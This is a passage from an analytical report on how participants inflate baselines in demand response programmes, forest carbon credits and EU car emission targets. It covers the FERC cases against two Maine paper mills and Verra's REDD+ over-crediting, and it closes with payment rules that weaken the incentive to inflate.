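Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, model this decision day by day. The customer knows its recent use and whether today has an event, but only the probability of an event tomorrow. They prove that the customer profits most by using at least its normal amount on ordinary days and at most its normal amount on event days. When events are rare enough, the most profitable amount of extra use can be zero.

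Wang and Tang also find that customers respond to an event only when their baseline is above a threshold, so under-crediting can prevent real reductions here too.

### Using more just before an event

Uncertainty about event days protects the same-day adjustment much less, because a customer who has advance notice of an event can use more electricity in the hours just before it. In the example, raising use then from 5 to 6 kWh costs $0.15, but it raises the adjustment to 1.2, the baseline from 5 to 6 kWh, and the payment by $1.25. Muthirayan and colleagues conclude that every customer in their model would push the adjustment to its cap, inflating the baseline by 20 percent. An operator could prevent this by announcing the event only after the hours used for the adjustment, but customers would then have less time to prepare.

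The adjustment can also cancel out inflation. If a household uses 6 kWh instead of 5 in every hour of the ten base days and then returns to normal on the event day, its use before the event is five sixths of its base-day average. The adjusted baseline is 6 × 5/6 = 5 kWh, and the household earns nothing from the extra electricity. A household that raises its use only in the hours when it expects events avoids this correction. If it also uses 20 percent more than normal just before the event, its baseline reaches 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 kWh.

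Other American operators use formulas that make baselines cheaper to inflate. Wang and Tang list the weekday rules of CAISO, the New York operator NYISO, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region. The costs below are calculated without same-day adjustments, for a customer who otherwise uses the same amount of electricity every day.

| Operator | Weekday baseline | Cost of raising it by 1 kWh | Events needed to make a profit |
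|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Average of the highest 4 of the last 5 non-event days | $0.60 | 1 |
| NYISO | Average of the highest 5 of the last 10 non-event days | $0.75 | 1 |
| CAISO | Average of all of the last 10 non-event days | $1.50 | 2 |

Choosing the days of highest use makes some sense because events tend to fall on days of high demand, when an average of ordinary days would be too low. But a customer can then inflate the baseline by wasting electricity on only some of the days. The baseline is cheapest to inflate under PJM's rule, though the inflated days also drop out of the calculation soonest.

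### Errors, holidays and deliberate inflation

An operator can pay for a reduction that never happened even if the customer did nothing to raise the baseline. Each household below earns the reward on 3 kWh:

| Household | Baseline (kWh) | Use without the event (kWh) | Actual use (kWh) | Real reduction (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off its air conditioning | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Needs less cooling because the weather has turned mild | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
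| Is away on holiday | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Used an extra 3 kWh on each base day | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the last household inflated its baseline. The operator can see each household's meter readings but not the "use without the event" column, so it pays all four the same amount.

Zhou, Balandat and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response*, call payments caused by estimation error "virtual reductions". They simulated a programme using meter data from Californian households and the 10-in-10 baseline. The company running the programme earned money for virtual reductions, and a more accurate baseline made them smaller.

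The way a company recruits customers can make these errors worse. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, the company ranks households by the lowest reward each would accept. A household whose baseline is above its expected use can profit without cutting back, so it accepts a low reward and the company picks it early. Bushnell described the same adverse selection in carbon offsets.

Baseline errors can be expensive even when they average out, because a programme may pay for apparent reductions without charging for apparent increases. Wang and Tang cite an earlier case study in which a utility paid at least half of its revenue as rebates solely because of inaccurate baselines.

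A randomised trial of the kind Bushnell suggested for carbon offsets could separate inflation from these errors, since mild weather and holidays would affect enrolled and other households equally. If enrolled households were inflating their baselines, they would use more electricity than the others on days without events, during the hours that count towards the baseline. Wolak (2006), *Residential customer response to real-time pricing*, tested pricing incentives in a randomised trial of households in Anaheim, California. Muthirayan and colleagues cite this study, among others, when they say that customers have an incentive to inflate their baselines.

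Households do not necessarily act on this incentive. Wang and Tang note that researchers have studied the accuracy of baselines far more than their manipulation. A household also has little to gain, since the summer plan above earns $3.50 and requires watching the meter on about 60 days. Large industrial customers can earn far more, and the best-documented cases involve two of them.

### Two paper mills in New England

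In 2007 ISO New England, the region's grid operator, ran a programme in which large customers offered to reduce their use on the next working day. A new customer's baseline was its average use of grid electricity, hour by hour, over its first five business days. After that, the operator updated the baseline daily with a weighted average of the old baseline and the latest meter readings, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer.

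Skipping these days had the same purpose as leaving event days out of the Californian average, but customers in New England could decide how often days were skipped. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which was below the market price almost every day, so the operator nearly always accepted it. A customer who made that offer every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely. It could therefore be paid for months against a baseline measured over five days, which made the ratio of crediting time to base time very high.

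Two paper mills in Maine, Rumford Paper and Lincoln Paper and Tissue, generated some of their own electricity. The programme counted only electricity from the grid, so a mill could raise its baseline by turning down its generator and buying the difference, without using more electricity in total or changing how it made paper.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, investigated after a referral from ISO New England's market monitor. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) covers the Rumford mill, whose generator normally supplied nearly all of its power. On five working days in July 2007, the mill cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 megawatts (MW) during the programme's hours, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. It then resumed normal operation and claimed the difference as a reduction every working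 day for over six months.

The plan came from Richard Silkman, managing member of the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, which received 5 percent of the payments. He had told Rumford that the baseline would not change as long as the operator accepted Rumford's offers. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy assured them it was.

Lincoln did much the same on a smaller scale. The mill turned down a generator by about 3 MW just before 7 a.m. on each of its five base days and turned it up again after 6 p.m., according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against it. The figures for Rumford's meter readings and first payment come from FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services.

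| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Grid use outside programme hours on base days | 5–10 MW | about 16 MW |
| Grid use in programme hours on base days | 30–45 MW | about 19 MW |
| Cost of the extra grid electricity | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Programme payment for the first day | $36,193 | $5,015 |
| Total programme payments | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
| The mill's share of the total | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
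| The mill's share divided by its cost | 24 | 38 |

At the rate of their first day's payments, Rumford recovered its costs in four days and Lincoln in three. New England's electricity consumers funded all the payments.

Lincoln's records also show how the rolling average could have corrected the inflation. ISO New England did not accept the mill's offers on seven days, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline. Over the whole period the baseline fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, which removed more than half of the 3 MW the mill had added.

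### What the companies answered

Neither Lincoln nor Competitive Energy Services disputed the main facts. They argued that what they had done was not fraud.

Lincoln said that nobody had explained how a customer with its own generator should set a baseline, and that no rule prohibited turning the generator down. FERC replied that the customer had nothing to set, because it only needed to operate as usual for five days. It added that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule.

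Lincoln also argued that a baseline without its generator was a reasonable forecast because the generator was unreliable. The daily schedule makes this hard to believe, because Lincoln ran the generator at its usual level outside the measured hours. A mill worried about breakdowns would have had no reason to turn it down only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. FERC's staff counted only five outages between April 2006 and July 2007 that were unrelated to mill downtime or scheduled repairs.

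Lincoln had a better argument when it claimed that the generator was "pre-existing" demand response. The generator did reduce the mill's load on the grid, and a programme could pay for that, but this one paid for a change in behaviour. If all on-site generation had counted, the operator could have measured the generator's output directly, without needing a baseline for grid use.

Competitive Energy Services argued that Rumford had no normal level of grid use, because its purchases and sales varied from hour to hour. This is a fair criticism of a five-day average, but it doesn't explain why the mill spent $120,000 on electricity that it could have generated more cheaply. The consultancy also pointed out that ISO New England had told Rumford to restore its July baseline after a generator failure in November. But FERC found that ISO New England had not known how the mill had produced that baseline.

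The consultancy also blamed the programme, arguing that a higher minimum offer would have let the baseline correct itself. The programme did have this flaw. In January 2008, ISO New England told market participants that several customers had learned to profit from inflated baselines, and it proposed linking the minimum offer to fuel prices. The minimum rose from $50 to $121 per MWh in February, and the programme stopped accepting Lincoln's offers. But FERC held that a weakness in the rules did not excuse exploiting it.

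The evidence of intent is much stronger here than for the HFC-23 plants, because FERC had emails and sworn testimony, while the CDM's investigators had to infer motives from waste ratios. Silkman had explained to Rumford in advance how the baseline would stay fixed, and Lincoln had checked with the company that enrolled it that accepted offers would keep its baseline fixed.

### How the cases ended

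Rumford settled in March 2013. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the $2.84 million it had received and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the mill was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, leaving an effective penalty of $200,000.

In August 2013 FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return $379,016. Lincoln didn't pay, and FERC took it to federal court. The mill filed for bankruptcy in 2015 while the case was pending. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) turned both sums into claims on the mill's remaining assets, which were unlikely to cover them in full. Lincoln neither admitted nor denied fraud, and no court had ruled on the question before the settlement.

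FERC also ordered Competitive Energy Services to pay a penalty of $7.5 million and return $166,841. Silkman's personal penalty was $1.25 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The company and Silkman settled for much less in November 2020. FERC lists penalties of $708,159 for the company and $600,000 for Silkman, plus the $166,841 to be returned. Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reports that they would pay the total of $1,475,000 over seven years.

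These reductions matter because the expected penalty is part of the cost of inflating a baseline. Rumford would have made about $2.72 million in profit if nobody had noticed. With the full $10 million penalty, the plan would have lost money on average if the chance of getting caught was above 21 percent. With the $200,000 that Rumford effectively paid, that threshold rises to 89 percent. A solvent company could not count on such a discount, and these figures exclude legal costs and reputational damage.

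### Later cases

FERC settled another inflation case in June 2013, with Enerwise Global Technologies, which managed demand response for customers in PJM. FERC found that the company had fraudulently inflated a customer's baseline to claim larger reductions. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty and returned $20,726. Troutman Energy Report identifies the customer as the Maryland Stadium Authority. Wang and Tang are probably referring to this case when they mention a stadium that switched on all its lights in the daytime to earn larger rebates.

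More recent cases involve other kinds of false or doubtful savings. In 2023 the steelmaker Big River Steel agreed to pay a $6 million penalty and return $15.9 million over its part in a demand response programme run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. It neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules, and FERC's summary does not mention an inflated baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) settled an investigation into how the demand response company Voltus and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, had registered customers with MISO.

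The largest penalty came in April 2026, when FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay $722 million and return about $410 million. FERC found that they had collected payments in the PJM and MISO electricity markets for an energy efficiency project that did not reduce energy use or cause the savings they sold. The paper mills, by contrast, had changed their behaviour for five days to create a false baseline.

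## Baselines raised on paper in forest credits and car emission targets

The paper mills had to buy unneeded electricity to raise their baselines, but forest project developers can raise theirs without clearing a tree, because the baseline is a forecast and developers have usually chosen the land, years and model used to make it. Carmakers in the European Union had a similar opportunity before 2021, when regulators planned to use the emission values of new cars as the starting point for later targets.

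### How a project forecasts clearing

Projects known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) sell credits for forest that would otherwise have been cleared. The non-profit organisation Verra has certified more of them than anyone else. Leaving aside deductions for leakage and other risks,

credits = (forecast clearing − observed clearing) × carbon dioxide stored per hectare.

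Almost all of a project's own forest is still standing when the project begins, so developers can learn little from its history about the threat it faces. They therefore use a reference area, other land that is supposed to have similar forest, roads and pressures. They measure how much forest that area lost over a historical period, often ten years, and extrapolate the loss as an average or a trend.

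Suppose a 100,000-hectare project stores 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and loses 400 hectares a year. Its reference area lost 0.5 percent of its forest in each of the first five years of the record and 1 percent in each of the last five. The developer could use any of these forecasts (the numbers are invented):

| Forecast | Baseline clearing per year | Credits per year |
|---|---|---|
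| Average of all ten years | 750 ha | 140,000 |
| Average of the last five years | 1,000 ha | 240,000 |
| Straight-line trend, averaged over the next ten years | about 1,500 ha | about 440,000 |

All three use the same accurate data, but the last earns three times as many credits as the first.

*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examines the four Verra methods that most projects have used. VM0006 and VM0009 apply the reference area's rate of loss to the project in proportion to its size. VM0009 fits an S-shaped curve, which can make the forecast jump in the project's first year and then grow almost exponentially. VM0007 and VM0015 add a risk map. Software ranks every patch of forest in the region by how likely people are to clear it, using factors such as slope and distance to roads, and assigns the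 forecast clearing to the riskiest patches first. The project's baseline includes only the clearing assigned to patches inside the project.

The three researchers, with funding from Carbon Market Watch, calculated seven alternative baselines for each of four projects. These are the totals for the first five years, in hectares of clearing:

| Project | Official baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
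|---|---|---|---|
| 1396, Colombia | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| 1112, Brazil | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| 934, Democratic Republic of Congo | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| 944, Peru | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Over the full study period, the highest alternative baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest. The average was that high mainly because of the projects in Brazil and Peru, as the ratio was about 3 in Colombia and 5 in Congo.

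A project's baseline depended heavily on the software used to make the risk map. Under VM0007, a neural network gave the Brazilian project a baseline of 8,713 hectares and another common algorithm gave it 320. In Peru the neural network gave the lower figure, 2,843 hectares against 11,853. Neither algorithm always gives the higher baseline, so a developer would have to try both to find out which pays more. Under the rules, developers are supposed to make several maps and keep the most accurate, but the standard of accuracy is low. A review scored nine projects' models from 0 to 100 percent on how well they reproduced past clearing. The best scored 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent. Early versions of two methods had required at least 40 to 80 percent, depending on the landscape.

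The official baselines in Colombia and Congo were higher than all seven alternatives, partly because they were calculated from different data. In Congo, the choice of reference area probably also contributed. The project used an area about 650 kilometres away that was apparently more populated and closer to large markets, whereas West and colleagues used the land around the project.

### Kariba's forecast

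The Kariba project in Zimbabwe used VM0009. Verra suspended the project in October 2023 after an article in The New Yorker, and two years later announced that the reference area had lost much less forest than the project had forecast. Kariba had received 26,822,953 credits, of which 15,220,520 (57 percent) were excess. Buyers had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits to offset their own emissions.

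VM0009 corrects for this by requiring the developer to regularly compare the forecast with what happened in the reference area. If the forecast was too high, the project receives fewer credits in later years. But Kariba's owner, Carbon Green Investments, withdrew the project from Verra's registry in 2024, so there are no later credits to reduce. South Pole, the company that developed the credits, maintains that it applied the method correctly and that the withdrawal prevented the correction. In a letter quoted in REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, the owner pointed out that the credits had passed five audits.

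Verra has asked the owner to buy and cancel replacement credits. In *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) estimate that replacing the used credits would cost around $37 million, and they doubt that the owner will pay. They argue that any developer with excess credits now has a reason to leave the registry instead of replacing them. If developers can do that, an inflated forecast costs them very little.

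Verra's calculation compares the reference area with its own forecast, so it would not detect a reference area that was under more pressure than the project from the start. The figure of 15.2 million could therefore be an underestimate. Badgley and colleagues mention that several rating agencies had suggested higher figures. The calculation also does not show whether anyone knew the forecast was too high.

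### Comparing projects with similar forest

Researchers can check a baseline afterwards against clearing in forest that had no project. Many have used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of such areas chosen so that their combined clearing before the project closely matches clearing in the project area. Clearing in the mix after the project begins estimates business as usual. Unlike a forecast, it reflects later changes in crop prices or law enforcement.

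In 2020 West, Börner and colleagues applied this to 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. They also ran the calculation on properties without a project to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, but the difference was larger than chance would explain at only one, Maísa. Nearly 40 percent of Maísa's 50,000 credits may still have been false. Eleven of the 12 baselines were higher than the clearing in the controls. The researchers cautioned that the controls did not match the projects perfectly, and that some projects may have needed more time to have an effect.

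A second study, published in Science in August 2023, covered 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. In the preprint *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) kept 26 sites after discarding those with poor controls. Six showed evidence of reduced clearing, four of them in Peru. For the 18 projects with enough data, developers had forecast 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent. The projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021, and 5.5 million is about 9 percent of that total.

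Tang and colleagues published a larger evaluation in Science in October 2025, covering 52 projects in 14 countries. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of them works, 32 percent of the project sites lost significantly less forest than their controls and 17 percent lost more. Real reductions backed an estimated 13.2 percent of tradable credits. Most of the Colombian projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times as high as the researchers estimated.

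The most recent results are in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), in which Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, 12 by a statistically significant amount. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), which implies that between 4 and 19 percent of the claimed reduction was real. A few large projects account for much of the excess, and without the nine biggest issuers the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved.

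These results are not fully independent, because the synthesis includes both of West's studies and an evaluation by Tang and colleagues. It also includes three studies that match small plots or single pixels of forest instead of building synthetic controls, so the finding of over-crediting does not depend on one technique.

### Objections from Verra and other scientists

Verra and several scientists rejected the 2023 results. Verra (2023) objected that the study covered only 24 of Verra's 93 registered projects and could not support conclusions about the rest. This criticism was reasonable given that the sample came from six countries, but the later evaluations cover many more projects and also find large over-crediting.

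Verra also pointed out, in answers that ClimatePartner reproduces, that two studies of the same 12 Brazilian projects had reached different results. West's team found less clearing than in the controls at 33 percent of the projects, while a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found less at 92 percent. Evaluators therefore disagree seriously about whether the projects reduced clearing, but less about over-crediting, because West and colleagues noted that even the average reduction in the 2022 study was far smaller than developers had claimed.

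The most detailed criticism came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Six of the eleven authors worked at the mapping company Space Intelligence, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. The paper identified two calculation errors. The original study had compared its results with the credits developers forecast instead of those they received, and it had understated the carbon saved per hectare. Correcting both raises the share of real credits from the published 6.1 percent to 9.8 percent.

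Their second objection is that the satellite map misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If it detects a share *R*<sub>d</sub> of real clearing and wrongly flags a share *R*<sub>f</sub> of standing forest, then

measured difference = true difference × (*R*<sub>d</sub> − *R*<sub>f</sub>).

For wet tropical forest, the shares are 0.83 and 0.002, so the study would have understated real reductions by 17 percent. Correcting for this raises the 9.8 percent figure to only about 12 percent. In drier parts of Africa, the shares are 0.19 and 0.08, and the understatement is 89 percent. An error that large could have hidden real reductions at the African sites, where the study found none.

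Swinfield and colleagues, who include West, later tested the general objection that public satellite maps show too little clearing. Inside 36 projects, a European Union map showed a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, while the developers' own maps showed 0.17 percent. This is good evidence against the objection, but Mitchard's group had criticised a different map, and the test could not cover reference areas because developers rarely report the clearing there.

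The strongest criticism concerns the control areas. Mitchard and colleagues found that three of the four controls for the Congolese project 934 were in savanna woodland, although the project is in dense rainforest. The whole project was inside a logging concession and none of the controls were. Permian Global, a project developer, found that the most heavily weighted control for one Colombian project was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon. Twenty-four of 30 sites failed stricter tests of how well the controls tracked the projects beforehand. Removing one step in selecting controls reversed the result at seven sites. These are good reasons not to trust the 2023 estimate for any single project.

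These criticisms do much less to defend the original baselines. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* (2024), by a firm that rates carbon credits, considers some of the criticism valid but the difference between 6 and 10 percent immaterial. Its example is a Tanzanian project that Mitchard's group had cited as a case of a bad control. The project had been losing about 7 hectares of forest a year, or 35 if the satellites missed four fifths of the clearing. Its official baseline rose from 21 hectares in 2017 to 547 in 2020, which is more than 15 times the 35-hectare figure.

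West has since accepted part of the methodological point, writing with Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that results can be sensitive to the method and that no single way of evaluating projects afterwards is definitive.

### Deliberate choice, bad forecasts or safe forest

Bad forecasting explains part of the gap between baselines and controls in Brazil. The government cut deforestation in the Amazon sharply between 2004 and 2012, but most projects had extrapolated their baselines from earlier years. Developers could hardly have predicted the full extent of that fall. The six countries in the 2023 study had no comparable decline, so West and colleagues blamed the methods used there and listed deliberate inflation as one of several possible reasons.

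Honest errors should produce baselines that are too low about as often as too high, but only three of the 44 projects in the 2026 synthesis were clearly under-credited. Adverse selection could also produce this imbalance, since developers with low forecasts have little reason to start a project. Remote forest also attracts developers because it is easier to keep standing.

Reference areas were more exposed to deforestation than the projects. Swinfield and colleagues could map them for 17 projects and found that they were easier to reach and already less forested. These reference areas lost 0.69 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 percent in the researchers' own controls, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant.

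The team then replaced parts of the evaluators' calculation with the developers' equivalents, one at a time, to see what closed the gap:

| Calculation | Median avoided clearing per year |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' estimate | 0.18% |
| With the developers' measurements inside the project | 0.20% |
| With the developers' reference areas as well | 0.64% |
| Adjusted for the developers' maps detecting less clearing there | 0.35% |
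| Developers' certified claim | 0.95% |

They attribute about 78 percent of the gap to the last step, the forecasting models, and 57 percent to the choice of reference area. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the map adjustment works in the opposite direction. That adjustment is an assumption carried over from the project areas. Without it, the models would account for about 40 percent of the gap, so it is uncertain whether the models or the reference area mattered more.

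Both involve choices that developers made with money at stake. Earlier research cited by Swinfield and colleagues found that developers tended to select the approved methods that gave higher estimates. For four projects, VM0006 produced baselines that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates, so better methods were available. In the 2024 comparison, 23 of the 28 alternative baselines were also lower than the official ones by the end of the period. Deliberate selection would produce this pattern, but so could developers who each used one method in good faith, if only those with generous results went ahead. Over-crediting is well established for these projects as a group, but intent has not been established for any particular project, and there is no evidence here like the emails in the paper mill cases.

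### Baselines for a whole jurisdiction

Verra released a replacement method, VM0048, in November 2023. It bases baselines on the average clearing in a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over a recent period of five or six years. Independent contractors prepare the data and a risk map, which is used to divide the expected clearing among projects. If a province lost 10,000 hectares a year and the map places 200 of them inside a project, the project's baseline is 200 hectares a year. The developer can no longer choose the reference area, the historical period or the model. Verra also cut the crediting period from ten years to six, according to Calyx Global. A separate standard, ART TREES, also uses jurisdictional averages for its baselines.

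A developer can still choose where to put the project. West and colleagues warned in 2024 that someone with local knowledge could pick forest that the map rates as threatened but that nobody intends to clear. The risk map also depends on modelling choices, although the developer who earns the credits no longer makes them.

A historical average is still a forecast. According to Swinfield and colleagues, actual clearing in jurisdictions without such programmes has differed from such forecasts by up to 100 percent. Those errors would cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but not if governments joined when they expected clearing to fall, or if landowners cleared more forest in anticipation of joining. The extra clearing would be physical inflation, as at the HFC-23 plants. The evaluations so far cover projects under the older methods, so they cannot show how much over-crediting remains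 under the new ones.

### Starting values for car emissions

The European Union required new cars to average 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2021. In 2017 the European Commission proposed further cuts of 15 percent by 2025 and 30 percent by 2030, measured from the 2021 level. Because the cuts were percentages, a higher 2021 level would allow new cars to emit more in 2025 and 2030.

The Union was also replacing its old laboratory test, NEDC, with a new one, WLTP, which generally gives different results for the same car. Regulators planned to convert the old limit using the ratio between average results on the two tests. The Öko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* explains that this unintentionally gave manufacturers a huge incentive to obtain high WLTP values. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, pointed out that manufacturers could do so and still meet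 the 95-gram limit.

In July 2018 the group released a letter and a technical paper from the Commission. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had found signs of inflated values, according to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate'*. Manufacturers had declared higher emissions than they measured, and they had also raised the measurements by testing cars with depleted batteries and altered gear-shift patterns. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* puts the first effect at 4.5 percent and the second at about 5 percent. For a car that really emits 100 grams per kilometre, the two together would have had this effect:

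| | Honest starting value | Inflated starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 100 g/km | 109.7 g/km |
| 2025 target (15% lower) | 85 g/km | 93.3 g/km |
| 2030 target (30% lower) | 70 g/km | 76.8 g/km |
| Real cut needed by 2025 | 15% | 6.7% |
| Real cut needed by 2030 | 30% | 23.2% |

A carmaker could have made more than half of the cut required by 2025 just by going back to testing its cars and declaring their emissions normally, because the inflated baseline would not have reflected any rise in emissions on the road.

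The Commission was cautious about the scale, writing that declared values "may be inflated" in a letter quoted in Wheels24's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018). A margin above the measured value can also be innocent, because it protects a maker whose production cars later test slightly worse than the first one, but that would not explain the depleted batteries.

Transport & Environment (2018) suspected collusion because many countries tax cars by their emissions, so a maker that declared high values alone would put its own customers at a disadvantage. This does not prove an agreement, because makers facing the same future targets could each have decided independently that a looser limit was worth a temporary tax increase.

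BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that the climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, promised to correct the starting point. Regulation 2019/631, adopted in April 2019, calculates it from measured values instead of declared ones, so carmakers gain nothing by declaring more than the test showed. The change does not by itself stop them from raising emissions during the test, so how strictly regulators control the battery and gear changes also matters.

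Once the starting value is fixed, manufacturers benefit from low figures instead. The same regulation requires national authorities to check the official values by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. The European Court of Auditors (2024) nonetheless recommended that the Commission obtain more assurance that cars emit what their makers declare.

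## Payment rules that weaken the reward for inflating a baseline

Most of these schemes pay a price *p* for each unit by which the measured level *m* is below the baseline *B*. To discourage inflation, an administrator can prevent the participant from influencing *B*, make the payment rise less with *B*, charge the participant for a higher *B*, or remove *B* from the payment formula. Each remedy has a drawback, and several stop inflation but still pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

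### Baselines that participants cannot move

An administrator can use a base period that ended before anyone knew about the scheme. The manager of the hypothetical factory ran it carelessly for a year to raise its baseline from 100 to 130 tonnes. If the administrator had used an earlier year, the baseline would have stayed at 100 tonnes, and the manager would have gained nothing by wasting $500 of material.

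Baselines set from old records tend to become less accurate as the records age. If a factory's baseline is 100 tonnes a year but its emissions were going to fall to 80 anyway, it can sell 20 false credits a year. Old records also guard against inflation only the first time, because when an administrator later renews the baseline with newer data, participants know which years will count, as European carmakers did with their 2021 test results. Operators of electricity programmes can hardly use old records, because a household's consumption last year is a poor guide to its consumption on a hot afternoon this week.

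A shared benchmark replaces each participant's own record with a figure for the whole group, usually emissions per unit of output. Suppose the benchmark is the average of 20 equal factories. If one of them emits 30 extra tonnes in the base year, the average rises by only 1.5 tonnes. That factory's extra payment over seven years at $10 a tonne is $105, so wasting $500 of material is no longer profitable. With three factories, the average would rise by 10 tonnes and the factory would earn $700, so the group has to be fairly large. Its members also have to act independently, because if all 20 emit 30 extra tonnes, each earns the full $2,100.

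Benchmarks make adverse selection worse when participants differ a lot. With a benchmark of 100 tonnes, a factory that would have emitted 70 can sell 30 credits without changing anything, while one that would have emitted 140 must cut 40 tonnes before it earns any credits. If the benchmark is per unit of output, a factory can still raise its total baseline by producing more. The administrator also needs reliable data from many similar sites, including competitors that do not want to share it.

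A baseline can come from a control group of people outside the scheme, measured over the same hours or years. The best way to form this group is the lottery among applicants that Bushnell suggested. Adverse selection then affects the lottery's winners and losers equally, so the difference between their averages estimates the real reduction.

Setting a baseline from a randomly chosen control group works for groups but not for individuals. Suppose households' consumption during an event typically varies by about 2 kWh around the mean. With 100 households in each group, chance alone typically makes the averages differ by about 0.3 kWh, so a real reduction of 1 kWh would be detectable. A lottery among the 19 HFC-23 plants would have revealed very little, because the plants were few and differed widely. A lottery also leaves willing applicants out of the scheme. In forests, a project that drives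 loggers into the control area raises its own baseline.

Muthirayan and colleagues add in their 2019 paper that control groups require extra recruits and meters, and that customers still have an incentive to inflate their baselines. This could happen if the operator pairs each participant with outsiders who used similar amounts in the past, because a household could use more during the matching period and be compared with heavier users.

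### Lower baselines and fewer credits

Administrators can also accept that baselines will be too high and make a deduction. The table shows three ways to do this at a price of $10 a tonne. The last two columns show what a participant earns by adding one tonne to its recorded baseline and by actually cutting emissions by one tonne.

| Rule | Payment | One inflated tonne | One real tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
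| No deduction | *p* × (*B* − *m*) | $10 | $10 |
| Subtract 20 tonnes from the baseline | *p* × (*B* − 20 − *m*) | $10 | $10 |
| Count 80% of the baseline | *p* × (0.8*B* − *m*) | $8 | $10 |
| Issue 0.8 credits per tonne | 0.8*p* × (*B* − *m*) | $8 | $8 |

A fixed deduction cancels some false credits but doesn't discourage inflation. Counting only a share of the baseline discourages it slightly. Issuing fewer credits per tonne discourages it by the same amount but also weakens the reward for real cuts.

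All three rules reduce what participants earn, and the participants whose cuts are expensive leave first. Suppose four plants would each emit 100 tonnes a year without any cuts, and each can cut this to 50. The cuts cost $1 a tonne at the first plant, $4 at the second, $7 at the third and $9 at the fourth. All four have inflated their recorded emissions to 120 tonnes a year, credits sell for $10 each, and buyers use every credit to emit another tonne.

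| Deduction | Baseline | Plants that join | Credits | Real reduction | Net change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | All four | 280 | 200 | +80 |
| 20 | 100 | All four | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | $1 and $4 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 60 | 60 | $1 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The first 20 tonnes of deduction remove all the over-crediting, and no plant leaves. The next 20 lower total emissions, but two plants leave and 100 tonnes of real reductions are lost. Those reductions would have cost $800, and buyers must now pay at least $1,000 to make the same cuts themselves. The last 20 tonnes cause the $4 plant to leave, with no further benefit to the atmosphere.

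A uniform deduction also penalizes honest participants. If the $7 plant had kept accurate records, a deduction of 20 tonnes would give it a baseline of 80. It would earn $300 for cuts costing $350, so it would stay out, while an identical plant with inflated records would join.

A plant joins when its credits are worth more than its reduction costs. At $10 a credit, the $7 plant therefore needs credits for at least 70 percent of its real reduction. An HFC-23 plant needed credits for only about 5 percent, because destroying a tonne of the gas cost at most about $6,000 and brought 11,700 credits, worth $117,000 at the same price. China's 65 percent tax raised that share to about 15 percent. The CDM's board could therefore cut the creditable waste ratio to 1 percent, which left a plant at 3 percent with a third of its credits, and still expect the plant to stay while credits sold for $10. A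 scheme for efficient boilers or cookstoves has much less room to cut credits before participants leave.

### The baseline standard under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which Article 6.4 of the agreement created, is the successor to the CDM. Its Supervisory Body adopted a baseline standard that took effect on 16 May 2025 and combines several of these remedies. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* gives three possible starting points:

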